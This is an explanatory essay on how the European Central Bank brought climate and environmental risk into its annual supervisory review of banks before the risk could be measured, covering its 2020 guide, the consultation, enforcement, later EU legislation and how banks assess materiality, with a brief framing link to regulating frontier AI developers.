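# How the European Central Bank supervised climate risk without reliable numbers, and what this means for regulators of frontier AI

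## Bank supervisory review and why climate risk is hard to measure

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and, since 2014, has also supervised their largest banks. In November 2020 it told those banks how it expected them to manage climate and environmental risks, its term for financial risks from climate change and environmental damage. Over the following years it checked what they had done, set deadlines, and backed some of the deadlines with daily penalties. When this work began, neither the banks nor the ECB could measure the risks well. By January 2026 the ECB was winding down the programme and making the work part of ordinary supervision (Donnery and Quagliariello 2026, *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, ECB blog).

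The ECB did all this through a power it already had, its yearly review of how each bank manages its risks. Comparing this review with the other bank rules shows why it suited the task.

### The three pillars

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the part that belongs to its owners, and this capital absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), agrees on international standards for how much capital banks need, which the European Union turns into law. According to a history of the rules by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the minimum is 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and a 2004 revision called Basel II organized the rules into three pillars.

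Pillar 1 is arithmetic. Each loan gets a weight according to its riskiness, and the bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of the weighted total. A €1 million loan to a company, at a weight of 100%, calls for €80,000 of capital. A mortgage of the same size at a weight of 35% calls for €28,000. With their supervisor's permission, large banks may work out many of the weights from their own estimates of two quantities. The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a year. The loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank then fails to recover. Together with the size of the loan they give the loss a bank should expect in an average year:

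*expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × amount outstanding*

Capital is there for the years that turn out worse than the average.

Pillar 1's formulas cover only the risks written into them, and Pillar 2 deals with the rest. Under the BIS's *Basel framework*, supervisors review whether a bank has enough capital and liquidity for all the risks in its business, especially those that Pillar 1 covers only in part. They also encourage good risk management. EU law requires every bank to run an internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), in which the bank judges how much capital its risks call for. The supervisor reviews that judgement and can demand changes or more capital.

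Pillar 3, on disclosure, requires banks to publish enough about their material risks and capital for outsiders to assess them. According to the BIS's *Pillar 3 framework* (2019), the purpose is market discipline, in which investors who can see that a bank is fragile charge it more for funding or take their money elsewhere.

### One year of review

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's "significant" banks, broadly those with more than €30 billion in assets plus some smaller ones that are especially important to their own country. There were 108 of them, according to a Dow Jones report on the 2026 review (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*). National authorities supervise the rest. Each significant bank has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff, which assesses the bank every year in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP).

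The bank submits an internal capital assessment, in which it lists its risks, estimates the capital each one needs, and tests whether the total would last through some bad years. The supervisory team compares this assessment and its supporting documents with the bank's regulatory reports, board papers, audit findings and the results of on-site inspections. The team's review covers four areas: the business model, internal governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity, which is the bank's ability to make payments when they fall due.

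The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) divides the team's work into three phases. Supervisors first gather data and decide which risks are material for the bank. A computer then produces a preliminary score from preset indicators. Finally, the supervisors look more closely and may raise or lower the score within a fixed range, recording their reasons. Scores run from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk).

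For risks to capital and liquidity, the supervisory team scores the level of the risk, based mostly on numbers, and separately scores how well the bank controls it. The control score covers who is responsible, what limits exist and whether the board gets good reports. If control is weak, the team can worsen the risk score. Otherwise the score stays the same. Scoring control separately matters for climate risk because, even without knowing how large a risk is, a supervisor can establish that a bank has nobody in charge of it, no data on it and no limit for it.

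The team next presents its draft conclusions to the bank's management, the bank responds, and the ECB adopts a decision. In the 2025 round, banks received the drafts by the end of July and the final versions, which apply in 2026, by the end of October. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) covers 105 banks. Their average score was 2.5, and no bank scored 1.

A supervisory decision can raise the amount of capital a bank must hold. The Pillar 2 requirement, a binding amount set for each bank, averaged about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets on top of the 8% minimum. At that average, a bank with €100 billion of such assets would need about €2.1 billion more capital. Buffers and non-binding guidance brought the average total to 15.6%. A decision can also require a bank to fix its data systems, strengthen its board or rewrite its stress tests, which supervisors call qualitative measures.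 According to *EZB*, a Reuters report (Becker, 2026), the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks in 2026, and more than half of the measures concerned credit risk or internal governance. Banks that do not fix serious weaknesses face enforcement.

### From a flood or a law to a loan loss

The ECB's *Guide on climate-related and environmental risks* (2020) distinguishes two sources of loss. Physical risk is the financial impact of a changing climate and a damaged environment. It can be acute, as with a flood or storm, or chronic, as with rising seas or growing water scarcity. Transition risk is the loss that can result from the move to a low-carbon economy, through new policy, new technology or changes in what customers and investors want.

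Both reach a bank through its existing business. The ECB treats them as drivers of the risks that banks already manage, above all credit risk, so no one can count "climate losses" separately. A mortgage default with a climate-related cause looks like any other mortgage default.

An example with invented numbers shows how a flood can raise a bank's expected losses. A bank has lent €200,000 against a house by a river. It puts the yearly probability of default at 1% and expects that a forced sale would bring in €180,000, a loss of 10% of the loan, so its expected loss is €200 a year. Then the river floods the town. The family has to pay for repairs and the local employer closes for months, so the probability of default rises to 2%. Buyers now know that the river can flood, so a forced sale would bring in only €140,000, a loss of 30%. The expected loss rises sixfold to €1,200 a year. Unlike ordinary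 bad luck, which affects borrowers one at a time, a flood affects a whole street at once, and the bank may hold most of the mortgages on it.

Transition risk can arise without any weather damage, for example when parliament sets a date after which offices below a certain energy standard cannot be let. A company that owns old office blocks must then pay for new heating and insulation or lose its tenants. Either way, it has less cash for interest payments, which raises the probability of default. The blocks that secure its loan are also worth less, which raises the bank's loss if the company defaults.

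### Why the usual method fails

Lenders normally estimate the probability of default by sorting past loans into groups of similar borrowers, counting how many in each group defaulted, and assuming that the next group will behave much like the last. A few years later, they compare the forecast with what happened. The ECB reasons similarly in its own review. The ECB methodology describes past developments as a key input because reliable data are generally available and help indicate what is to come. The ECB also back-tests the indicators behind its automatic scores.

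Banks have little data on climate risk. Past floods happened in a cooler climate, and no modern economy has yet completed a move away from fossil fuels, so there are no records of which loans went bad during such a move. In the flood example, the bank can look up the 1% and the 10% in its records, but it has to guess the 2%, the 30% and the chance of the flood itself.

The long time horizon of climate risk makes it harder to measure. Banks usually plan their capital about three years ahead, and the standard probability of default covers only the next twelve months. The ECB expected climate and environmental risks to materialise mainly in the medium to long term, beyond the usual planning horizon and the life of the average loan. Short loans give banks some protection because they can be repaid before the risks materialise, but banks often renew them and so remain exposed. Losses can also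 come well before the physical damage. A house by the river loses value as soon as buyers expect floods in 2045.

The size of climate losses and who bears them also depend on when governments act and how abruptly. A government that acts early brings transition losses forward but spares banks some physical losses later. One that delays may leave banks with both, as damage mounts and policy then changes suddenly. Banks have no past frequency from which to estimate the chance that a future parliament will adopt a carbon tax. Even so, large estimates were circulating by 2020. The ECB cited a 2016 estimate that European financial institutions had more than €1 trillion of exposure to fossil fuel firms and could lose €350 billion to €400 billion even in an orderly transition. But such an estimate gives only the loss in a particular future. To set capital by the usual method, a supervisor would also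 want to know how likely that future is.

The climate may not change smoothly either. Parts of it, such as ice sheets, may have tipping points, thresholds past which they keep changing even if temperatures stop rising. A curve fitted to the years before a threshold is a poor guide to the years after it. Local economies can also change abruptly. If insurers withdraw from a stretch of coast, houses there may become almost impossible to mortgage within a season or two, though the sea has risen by only millimetres.

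The last difficulty was that banks lacked facts about their own borrowers. To estimate flood losses, a bank needs to know where a company's factories and main suppliers are, but a loan file may hold only the head office address. For office blocks, it needs energy ratings. In a joint survey by the ECB and the European Banking Authority, the EU's rule-writing agency for banks, institutions broadly accepted that the risks were material, but most had no tools to assess the effect on their balance sheets. The Basel Committee's *Climate-related financial risks* (2021) described the same problem internationally. Work on measurement had concentrated on near-term transition risks and on credit risk, and banks still needed more detailed data and forward-looking methods.

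### Risk, uncertainty and the green swan

The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction that fits this predicament. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. His example of a risk was champagne bottles bursting. The share that bursts is known and nearly constant, so the maker treats the loss as a cost like any other. Under uncertainty, nobody can calculate such a share, because the case is too unlike earlier ones to be grouped with them.

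Pillar 1 capital requirements are designed for risks whose probabilities can be estimated. Much of climate risk is uncertainty in Knight's sense, meaning that the probabilities are unknown. This limits what a bank can calculate, but it can still choose sensibly. Suppose a bank can lend to owners of old offices or to owners of efficient ones, and does not know how likely climate policy is to turn strict. Lending to the owners of old offices gains 10 if policy stays lax and loses 20 if it turns strict. Lending to the owners of efficient offices gains 6 if policy stays lax and 4 if it turns strict. If the bank chooses the old offices and policy turns strict, it ends up 24 worse off than if it had chosen the efficient ones. If it chooses the efficient offices and policy stays lax, it ends up only 4 worse off than if it had chosen the old ones. A bank that wants to keep its worst regret small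 therefore lends to the owners of efficient offices, and it needs no probabilities to decide. *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity* (2026) applies this rule, called minimax regret, to bank lending under a set of climate scenarios. The paper states explicitly that its framework is not a model for regulatory capital. The rule ranks lending choices, but a supervisor cannot use a ranking to work out how much capital a bank should hold.

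*The Green Swan*, a book by Patrick Bolton and four co-authors that the BIS published in January 2020, makes the case against measurement most strongly. The title plays on Nassim Taleb's "black swan", a rare and extreme event that people can explain only after it has happened. A green swan is also extreme and hard to forecast, but Bolton and his co-authors thought that some mixture of physical and transition risks was highly likely to arrive, even though nobody could say when or in what form. They also thought that the damage could exceed that of an ordinary financial crisis and, unlike a crash, might be irreversible, and that the chain reactions between climate, economy and politics were too complex for existing models. They concluded that extrapolating from past data could not work for climate risk and that better models would help only to a limited extent. They considered it more honest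 to use scenarios of possible futures, though no scenario could capture everything, and central banks could not solve the problem without governments.

Supervisors were more hopeful about measurement. In November 2020 the ECB acknowledged that methods were still evolving and expected them to mature. In April 2021 the Basel Committee similarly said that climate risks fit into the traditional categories of financial risk, and that the ability to estimate them would improve as banks and supervisors filled the gaps in data and method (release reproduced in Finextra's *Basel Committee publishes analytical report on climate related financial risk*).

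Each side is right about a different part of the problem. Banks can reduce some gaps in their knowledge with money and effort, for example by buying flood maps and asking borrowers for energy certificates. But borrower data can't show what a parliament will do in 2035 or where an ice sheet's tipping point lies. Still, Bolton and his co-authors agreed with the ECB that central banks should not wait for a reliable number, and the ECB asked banks to start improving their practices at once with the tools they had.

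The ECB had to act on climate risk before anyone could measure it, and it did so through its existing annual review of banks. This is why the case interests people who think about regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

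## What the ECB asked of banks, and with what legal force

Before it told banks what to do about climate risk, the ECB surveyed a sample of them and read their public disclosures and some of their internal capital assessments. Most banks treated climate as a matter of corporate social responsibility. Many listed it among their risks or refused to lend to certain industries, but only a few had included it in a stress test. In the guide that its Governing Council adopted on 26 November 2020, the ECB asked banks to manage climate risk as a financial risk.

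### The thirteen expectations

The ECB linked each of the guide's four chapters of expectations to rules that banks already had to obey. Most of these rules are in the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU law on how banks must run themselves and how supervisors review them. The disclosure rules are in a companion law, the Capital Requirements Regulation.

| Chapter | Expectations | Subjects | Main existing rules |
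|---|---|---|---|
| Business model and strategy | 1–2 | Business environment, strategy | Directive, Articles 73 and 74 |
| Governance and risk appetite | 3–6 | Board, risk limits, responsibilities, internal reports | Directive, Articles 74, 76 and 91 |
| Risk management | 7–12 | Overall framework, credit, operational and market risk, stress tests, liquidity | Directive, Articles 73, 79, 83 and 85 |
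| Disclosure | 13 | Publication of material risks and key figures | Regulation, Articles 431 and 432 |

Under Expectation 3, the ECB wants a bank's board to name the members or committees responsible for climate and environmental risks, and to consider whether its members know enough about these risks. The board should also decide which of them are material to the bank and record the information behind that decision.

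Expectation 4 concerns risk appetite, meaning how much risk of each kind the board is willing to take. A bank should choose indicators for its climate risks, set limits on them, and have a procedure for when it exceeds a limit. It might cap its lending in a region that floods often. The ECB wanted numerical indicators, but it accepted written statements while a bank worked on its figures. It made a similar allowance for internal reports under Expectation 6. A bank that could not yet produce a complete report should list the data it needed, compare the list with the data it had, and draw up a plan to get the missing data.

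Expectation 7, which deals most directly with missing numbers, is that banks should quantify climate risks when they judge how much capital they need. The ECB repeated a rule from its older guidance on internal capital that a bank should not leave out a risk because it is hard to quantify or because the data do not exist. The bank can use plausible assumptions and proxies instead. For example, a bank without energy certificates for the houses it has financed could estimate their energy efficiency from the year they were built.

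Under Expectation 8, banks should consider climate at every relevant stage of a loan, including when they judge whether the borrower might default, value the property behind the loan by its location and energy efficiency, and set the interest rate. The ECB illustrated this with practices it had seen. One bank was developing "shadow" probabilities of default, which took climate into account and would appear next to the ordinary ones. A large gap between the two would prompt the bank to consider reducing the risk. Another bank offered cheaper mortgages on homes with better energy labels, as long as it still expected to meet its profit target for mortgages. A third raised its internal risk weights by up to a quarter for the projects and borrowers that did the most environmental damage. The ECB added that these illustrations did not necessarily meet all its expectations.

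A supervisor can check much of this from board minutes, organisation charts and loan files. The quality of a bank's estimates is harder to check, and the guide contains no benchmark for them.

### Climate as a driver of existing risks

Because the ECB treated climate as a driver of existing risks, it could link every chapter to existing law. Under Article 73 of the directive, banks must have enough internal capital for the risks to which they "are or might be exposed". The article does not list causes, so it already covers credit losses that follow a flood.

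The same reasoning applies to other kinds of risk. Investors may suddenly mark down the bonds of oil companies, which is market risk. A storm may put a data centre out of action, which is operational risk. After a flood, customers may withdraw savings to pay for repairs and leave the bank short of cash, which is liquidity risk. Because one event can create all of these risks, the ECB wanted banks to look for concentrations of risk across the categories as well as within them.

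A separate category of climate risk with its own capital charge would have required new legislation and a formula for the charge, which nobody had the loss data to write. The ECB relied on existing law instead, so it could apply its guide from the day of publication.

According to the ECB's *Feedback statement* (2020), some respondents to the public consultation on the draft challenged this reasoning, arguing that banks should have to assess the materiality of risks but not of risk drivers. This change could have removed much of the guide's substance, because a bank could have recorded that credit risk was material, as it is for any lender, without ever looking at floods. The ECB responded by stating in Expectation 7.2 that banks should include climate and environmental risks in their materiality assessments, for all business areas and over the short, medium and long term.

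Using existing categories also meant using existing tools, some of which are poorly suited to climate risk. Respondents pointed out that the models large banks use to estimate their own risk weights have a fixed time horizon, so adding climate to them might change little. The ECB answered, correctly, that it did not prescribe any particular method. But this does not solve the problem, because a twelve-month probability of default will barely reflect a loss that the bank expects in 2040.

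Banks that use such models also worried that changing a model can require an application to the supervisor, and they wanted the option of adding new tools to the process instead. The ECB left its text unchanged. Its position was that once a bank has found material new information about its borrowers, the information belongs in the rating system, even if that means a formal model change.

Treating climate as a driver also limited what the ECB could ask for. Some respondents wanted it to encourage green lending, or to expect banks to limit and compensate for the environmental damage they finance. The ECB declined, because its task as a supervisor is to keep banks safe and sound. A loan to a polluting factory concerns it only if the pollution could cost the bank money, for example through a carbon tax, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. The ECB still wanted banks to consider the emissions of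 the companies they finance, as an indication of the banks' exposure to such costs. Other respondents noted that a bank can add to risks to the whole financial system without bearing them itself. The ECB acknowledged this and replied that it had written the guide under its mandate to supervise individual banks.

### What respondents objected to

The consultation ran from 20 May to 25 September 2020 and drew 798 comments from 49 respondents. Banking and market associations wrote 374 of these, and consultancies, campaign groups and research institutes wrote 291. Only eight banks replied in their own name. The ECB grouped the main comments into 105 points and changed its text in response to about half of them, mostly by clarifying wording or adding examples. It conceded little of substance on legal status, timing or missing data.

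Several respondents wanted the ECB to state more clearly that the guide was not binding. It replied that the text already did so, and that it was not prescribing methods. Some had read one passage as requiring banks to report their shortcomings unprompted, and the ECB clarified that supervisors would ask first. Others wanted an assurance that falling short of the expectations would not raise a bank's capital requirement. The ECB said only that it did not intend to reflect such shortcomings in capital requirements immediately, and that it did not rule out action in individual cases. Some respondents, by contrast, thought the matter urgent enough for a more binding text.

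Respondents asked the ECB to phase in its expectations. Some suggested a date for each expectation, some wanted banks to choose their own order, and some wanted to deal with climate before other environmental risks. The ECB refused because, it said, every expectation rested on law already in force. This was consistent, since a supervisor can hardly phase in a duty that already exists. In practice, though, banks got something close to a phase-in. The ECB asked them only to start improving promptly, and Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its Supervisory Board, later described the whole effort as a "multi-year approach" (Elderson (2026), in *Interview with Bloomberg*).

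Respondents also listed what they could not yet measure, including the emissions of their borrowers' suppliers and customers. They suggested that the disclosure expectations should apply only to the extent that clients had made the information available. The ECB acknowledged the gaps but would not add this caveat, because the regulation already required banks to convey their risk profile comprehensively. Supervisors would discuss the gaps with each bank instead. The ECB did add the passage allowing stand-ins and plausible assumptions. A more fundamental objection was that quantitative tools might never capture the main uncertainties, and that building them would take resources from measures banks could use immediately. The ECB replied that banks could combine qualitative and quantitative tools, and pointed to scenario analysis.

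Respondents had more success with proportionality, the principle that demands on a bank should match its size and risks. In the draft, the ECB expected banks to consider climate at "all stages" of granting credit. It changed this to "all relevant stages", and it replaced a duty to verify clients' information with a duty to check that it was plausible. But the ECB set no threshold below which climate risk would count as immaterial, and it gave small banks no general exemption. A small lender whose loans are all in one valley may be more exposed to floods than a large bank with loans across Europe.

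Two other complaints concerned the ECB itself. Some respondents thought it should develop its own measuring tools and set standards rather than rely on the industry to invent them. The ECB answered that identifying material risks was the banks' responsibility, and that it was developing its own approach with other supervisors. Others asked it to make sure its supervisors were able to judge banks' work on climate. It replied that it "adheres to high supervisory standards", which did not really address their request.

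### How a non-binding text gains force

From early 2021, the Joint Supervisory Teams were to ask banks where their practices differed from the guide and what they planned to do about it. Banks were free to explain that they did things differently. But the same teams also score each bank's governance and risk control every year, so banks had good reason to take the questions seriously.

If discussion with a bank does not work, the ECB can turn to the law behind the expectation. Suppose a bank has lent heavily along a river and has no limit on such loans. Departing from Expectation 4 in this way is not in itself a breach of law, but Article 74 of the directive requires a bank to have "effective processes to identify, manage, monitor and report" its risks. The supervisory team can argue that this bank does not have them. The ECB can then adopt a binding decision that orders the bank to correct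 the weakness by a certain date, and the bank can contest that decision in court. The decision's legal basis is the directive and the facts about the bank, while the guide shows what the ECB regards as sound practice.

The ECB took this route with some of the banks. It published the expectations in 2020, had banks assess themselves and draw up action plans in 2021, and reviewed their progress in 2022. It then set a deadline of the end of 2024, with earlier milestones. By February 2026 it had issued 32 formal decisions, according to Elderson. The penalties apply when a bank breaches one of these decisions. Mondaq's *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests* explains that a bank risks a penalty if, for example, it fails to build a stress-testing framework that a decision requires, but that the ECB does not directly punish a bad result in a climate stress test.

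This arrangement is practical for a risk that nobody can measure well, because the ECB can publish an expectation without waiting for legislation, revise it as methods improve, and has to prove a legal case only against the banks that hold out. The drawback is that banks may treat every sentence of a guide as a rule, because they do not know which ones a supervisor will insist on. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), three lawyers at PwC Legal, write in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* that the ECB's many publications may have worked in practice as an extra layer of "quasi-rules".

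### From expectations to legislation

In May 2024, the EU's legislators put the central demands into law by adopting Directive 2024/1619, which amends the Capital Requirements Directive. Article 73 now requires banks to consider the short, medium and long term when they cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks with internal capital. A new Article 87a requires them to have strategies, policies, processes and systems for identifying, measuring, managing and monitoring these risks.

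The largest addition is in Article 76. A bank's board must draw up plans, with quantifiable targets, for dealing with the financial risks that arise from ESG factors, including risks from the move to a climate-neutral economy. Supervisors assess these plans, which they call prudential transition plans, and can require a bank to strengthen its targets and measures. The 2020 guide included many of the elements, such as indicators, limits and long-term scenarios, but set no expectation that banks combine them in such a plan.

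Member states had to apply most of the new provisions from 11 January 2026. A directive reaches banks through national law, so the date in each country depends on when it passed its own. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on managing ESG risks, published in January 2025, also apply from 11 January 2026, though small and simple banks have up to a year longer. The guidelines explain how banks should assess the risks and what the plans should contain, and they set the long-term horizon at ten years or more, whereas the ECB's guide had defined it as more than five. Such guidelines have less force than law but more than advice, because banks and supervisors must make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

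While these duties were taking effect, the EU was cutting back other sustainability rules. In April 2025 it gave many companies two more years before they had to start publishing sustainability reports. Banks had counted on such reports for data about their borrowers, so they had to find more of it themselves.

Supervisors have started to work with the new provisions. In January 2026 the ECB (2026) listed assessing banks' transition plans among its priorities. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB updates good practices for climate and nature related risk management* (2026) reports that by May the ECB had found that planning practices were still developing and differed widely from bank to bank. The ECB had just updated its collection of good practices, which now also points smaller and less exposed banks to simpler methods and publicly available tools. In June the European Banking Authority published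 revised guidelines for the yearly supervisory review, whose new elements include environmental ones, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final revised guidelines on SREP and supervisory stress testing* (2026).

### The 2026 review of ECB guides

On 26 June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it had reviewed about 130 of its guides, letters, reports and methodologies and was discontinuing around 40 of them. The ECB seems to have kept its climate guide unchanged. The guide is not among the 39 titles in the list that Huertas and colleagues reprint, most of which concern the pandemic, bankers' pay and superseded procedures. The ECB also did not name it among the guides it planned to revise.

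In July 2024 the ECB put a draft guide on governance and risk culture out for consultation, and it received more than 1,000 comments. It has now dropped its plan to issue expectations on the subject and will publish a report on good practices instead. A bank can disregard a good practice and still comply fully with the law, provided its own arrangements suit its risks.

The review may also change how supervisors use the guides that remain. Elderson (2026) announced it in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, writing that a bank's departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction". Supervisors should start from the underlying risk, consider whether the bank's own arrangements are sound, and explain how their conclusion follows from the law. The ECB is training its staff to work this way. Formally, little has changed, because the climate guide was never binding.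 But the instruction implies that some supervisors had been using guides as checklists, and it gives banks a better argument for departing from them.

That argument may be of little use on climate, because the revised directive now covers much of the same ground and a bank that sets the guide aside still has to meet the legal duties. Huertas and colleagues expect guides to keep shaping the questions supervisors ask and how they compare banks. They advise a bank that departs from a guide to keep a short file on the legal requirement, the alternative it chose, the evidence that the alternative works and who approved it. They warn that pointing out that the guidance is non-binding will not by itself answer a supervisor's concern.

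## How a bank judges whether a risk it cannot measure is material

Several expectations in the ECB's guide apply only to material risks, meaning those large enough to matter to the particular bank. Each bank carries out a materiality assessment, in which it decides and documents which climate and environmental risks could matter to it, where and over what period. If it finds material climate risks, it should consider building them into its stress tests, check whether they could drain its cash, and publish figures on them, but it has much less to do if it finds none.

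The ECB therefore made the materiality assessment the first milestone. *Walking the talk* (2022), the ECB's report on its review of 107 significant banks, gave the banks until the end of March 2023 to have a sound and comprehensive assessment. They had until the end of 2023 to bring the risks into their strategy, governance and risk management, and until the end of 2024 to include them in stress tests and internal capital. Some banks got slightly later dates because of their circumstances, but the ECB did not accept a missing materiality assessment as an excuse for slow progress. In 2021, two-fifths of the banks had either no assessment or one with significant shortcomings.

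"Material" here means financially material to the bank, not "dual materiality", a wider idea raised in the ECB's consultation that also covers the bank's effect on the environment. There is no common threshold, so each bank applies its own definition and repeats the assessment at least once a year.

### From a list of hazards to a finding

The ECB has published two collections of methods that it saw banks use. *Good practices for climate-related and environmental risk management* (2022) contains 26 practices from more than 25 banks. An updated edition, *Good practices for climate and nature risk management* (2026), adds examples from more than 60 banks. The banks are anonymous, and the ECB may have altered or combined their practices for illustration. The collections are good evidence of what banks do but contain little evidence about whether the resulting estimates are accurate.

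A bank starts with a list of risk drivers, the events and trends that could cause it losses. It compiles this list using its own specialists, scientific literature and published climate scenarios. The ECB's sample list has about 25 entries, including floods, droughts, environmental taxes, new technology, changes in investors' behaviour and invasive species. The ECB revises its list in response to events, and the 2026 edition replaced the 2022 entry "climate protectionism" with "geopolitical fragmentation".

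Next, the bank traces how each driver could affect its business. A river flood, for example, can damage farmers' harvests, mortgaged houses and the bank's own offices. One bank in the ECB's collection scored the severity of every driver for every industry it lent to, using emissions data, reinsurers' records of extreme weather and the judgement of its sector specialists. It then gave each industry two ratings, its highest score for physical risk and its highest score for transition risk. An average could have hidden a severe flood risk among several mild risks.

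The bank must also choose the time period over which to assess losses. The bank just described scored the severity it expected within five years, which would leave out a loss due in 2040. Another bank, according to the ECB, concluded that climate would affect it only in the longer term. It added up the losses it expected by 2050 under one scenario, divided the total by the number of years remaining, and decided to hold extra capital equal to five years' worth. If, for illustration, the total were €250 million over 25 years, or €10 million a year, the bank would hold €50 million. This method lets a bank include distant losses in a short capital plan. But it spreads the loss evenly, and a flood or a new law may cause most of it in a single year.

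Then the bank needs an indicator of how large each risk is. The simplest is a count of exposures, such as the value of loans on buildings with poor energy ratings. A more demanding method combines maps of floods, droughts and wildfires with information on building types in each postcode to estimate damage to the properties that secure the bank's loans. For damage to its reputation, one bank described specific cases and asked several experts to estimate the lowest, highest and median plausible loss. The experts discussed and adjusted their estimates in workshops before the bank combined them. This method produces a number without any loss data, and the spread between the lowest and highest estimates gives some idea of how uncertain the experts are. But the discussion may narrow that spread even if the experts learn nothing new.

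The bank compares the result with a threshold. The ECB found four kinds in use:

- the effect on the bank's capital;
- the effect on its liquidity;
- the share of its total exposure that an event would affect;
- a qualitative judgement, for example of the harm to its reputation or its ability to comply with the law.

Finally, the bank records its findings in a risk inventory and acts on them. Some banks cut their lending limits for sensitive industries by 5% to 10%. Others run additional stress tests or set capital aside. One bank updates its inventory continuously. For each possible event, its staff enter a cost in euros and a score for how often it might happen into a central system, which multiplies the two. If drought and heat both contribute to an event, staff use weights to divide the result between the two hazards.

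### One portfolio, two findings

An invented example shows how much depends on the assumptions. A bank has €10 billion of mortgages, of which €800 million are on homes in flood zones. It calls any loss above €50 million material. It estimates the loss from a serious flood as follows:

*loss = loans in flood zones × share that default × share of their value lost*

If 10% of the exposed loans default and the bank loses 30% of the value of those defaulted loans, the loss is €24 million and the flood risk is immaterial. If 20% default and the bank loses 50% of their value, the loss is €80 million and the risk is material. Only the assumed default and loss rates differ between the two cases. The bank reaches its materiality threshold when it loses 6.25% of the exposed lending, for example when a quarter of the loans default and it loses a quarter of their value. A bank that has never had such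 a flood cannot tell from its own records whether its loss would be above or below 6.25%.

The result also depends on which loss the bank compares with the threshold. Suppose the flood that costs €80 million has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the average annual loss is €0.8 million. A bank that compares this average with its €50 million threshold will call the risk immaterial even on the pessimistic assumptions, but it will call the risk material if it uses the full €80 million. Both figures are useful, but a bank that reports only the average doesn't show how much it could lose in a year when the flood happens.

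Suppose the same bank expects to lose €24 million from the flood, €12 million from houses that crack as dry soil shrinks, and €20 million from stricter energy rules for buildings. Each amount is below the threshold, but together they come to €56 million. The ECB added a practice for such cases in 2026, after seeing banks conclude that risks they had dismissed one by one were material in combination. Some of these banks simply add up the amounts. This may count the same loss twice, and it may miss how one event worsens another, as when a drought hits an area that has already lost much of its plant and animal life.

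A threshold based on exposure avoids much of this guesswork, because the bank does not have to estimate defaults or house prices. If the invented bank calls a hazard material whenever it affects more than 5% of its mortgages, the flood risk qualifies, since flood-zone loans make up 8% of them. But this rule treats a street where cellars get wet the same as one where the water reaches the first floor, so it works best for deciding which risks to examine more closely.

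### What a supervisor can test

A supervisor can check whether the assessment covers all the bank's main business. If the bank in the example had used old flood maps and counted only €450 million of the €800 million, even the pessimistic assumptions would give a loss of €45 million, just below the threshold. The supervisor could find this error by comparing the addresses behind the mortgages with current flood maps, without having to predict the next flood.

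Supervisors can also inspect the data and the reasoning. They can find out how many of the addresses are guesses and ask why the bank chose 10% and 30%. They can look for inconsistencies too. A bank may have assumed a 30% loss in its climate assessment but a 50% loss when it priced the same loans, or it may apply a lower threshold to its other risks than to climate.

In 2022 the ECB tested banks in roughly this way. It read their policies and supporting documents, then interviewed them about individual clients. For the interviews on credit, market and operational risk, supervisors selected some of the largest clients that might face elevated risk and requested their files. To find these clients, they compared companies' production plans for the next five years with a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. One power company had expanded its coal capacity in 2021 and had no concrete plans to add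 any other kind until 2025. The supervisors then checked whether the bank had noticed the risk, assessed it and acted on it. This is a good test of whether an assessment affects lending, although it covers only a few clients at each bank.

None of these checks can establish whether €24 million or €80 million is the better estimate. Even a real flood would provide little evidence, since the next one might be deeper or hit a town with fewer jobs. The German Banking Industry Committee, which represents the country's banking associations, objected on these grounds in its *Comments on the ECB Guide on Climate-Related and Environmental Risks* (2023). It argued that the necessary data did not exist, that scenarios and models were at an early stage, and that banks could draw reliable conclusions only after establishing and testing the correlations over a longer period.

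The committee was right about reliability, but a bank that waited for tested correlations would have to wait for the losses that the assessment is meant to anticipate. It can instead establish that 8% of its mortgages are on properties in flood zones, calculate the loss under several assumptions, and show which assumptions would change its finding. A supervisor who sees both the €24 million and the €80 million estimates knows that the finding depends heavily on the assumptions, and could not tell this from a single figure.

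### Finding nothing and listing everything

Banks have a reason to prefer the lower figure. If a bank finds a risk material, it has to collect more data, set new limits, run further stress tests and perhaps hold more capital. The bank also chooses the assumptions and the threshold itself. If the invented bank raised its threshold to €100 million, the flood risk would be immaterial in both calculations.

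The main safeguard against this is the board's written record of how it decided which risks are material, and the record matters most when the board decides that none are. For the invented bank, a useful record would include the names of the flood maps, the lending and time periods covered, the source of the 10% and the 30%, the calculation that produced the €80 million, and the bank's reasons for considering that outcome too unlikely to count. Another person could then repeat the work and disagree with a particular step.

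Banks at first documented these judgments poorly. In a review of public disclosures, the ECB found that only 8% of the banks that called climate risks immaterial had substantiated the claim. Some may have had better reasons in their internal files. The 2022 review did look at internal documents. Of the 107 banks, 21 did not report a material exposure, and the ECB found that none of these had comprehensively covered its main types of risk and its main portfolios. So none of the 21 had done enough work to support its conclusion. This does not prove that they set out to find nothing, because nearly all the other banks had gaps too.

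The ECB also found that banks that added numerical and forward-looking methods to their qualitative assessments were more likely to find the risks material. These methods may detect risks that qualitative assessments alone miss. But banks with more exposure also have more reason to use them, and the ECB's figures do not separate the two explanations.

The share of banks that consider themselves materially exposed rose from 56% in 2021 to 80% in 2022, and the ECB says it is now above 90%. Much of the rise probably comes from better assessments, but some may come from caution, because a bank that calls a risk material is less likely to face questions about its reasoning than one that dismisses it.

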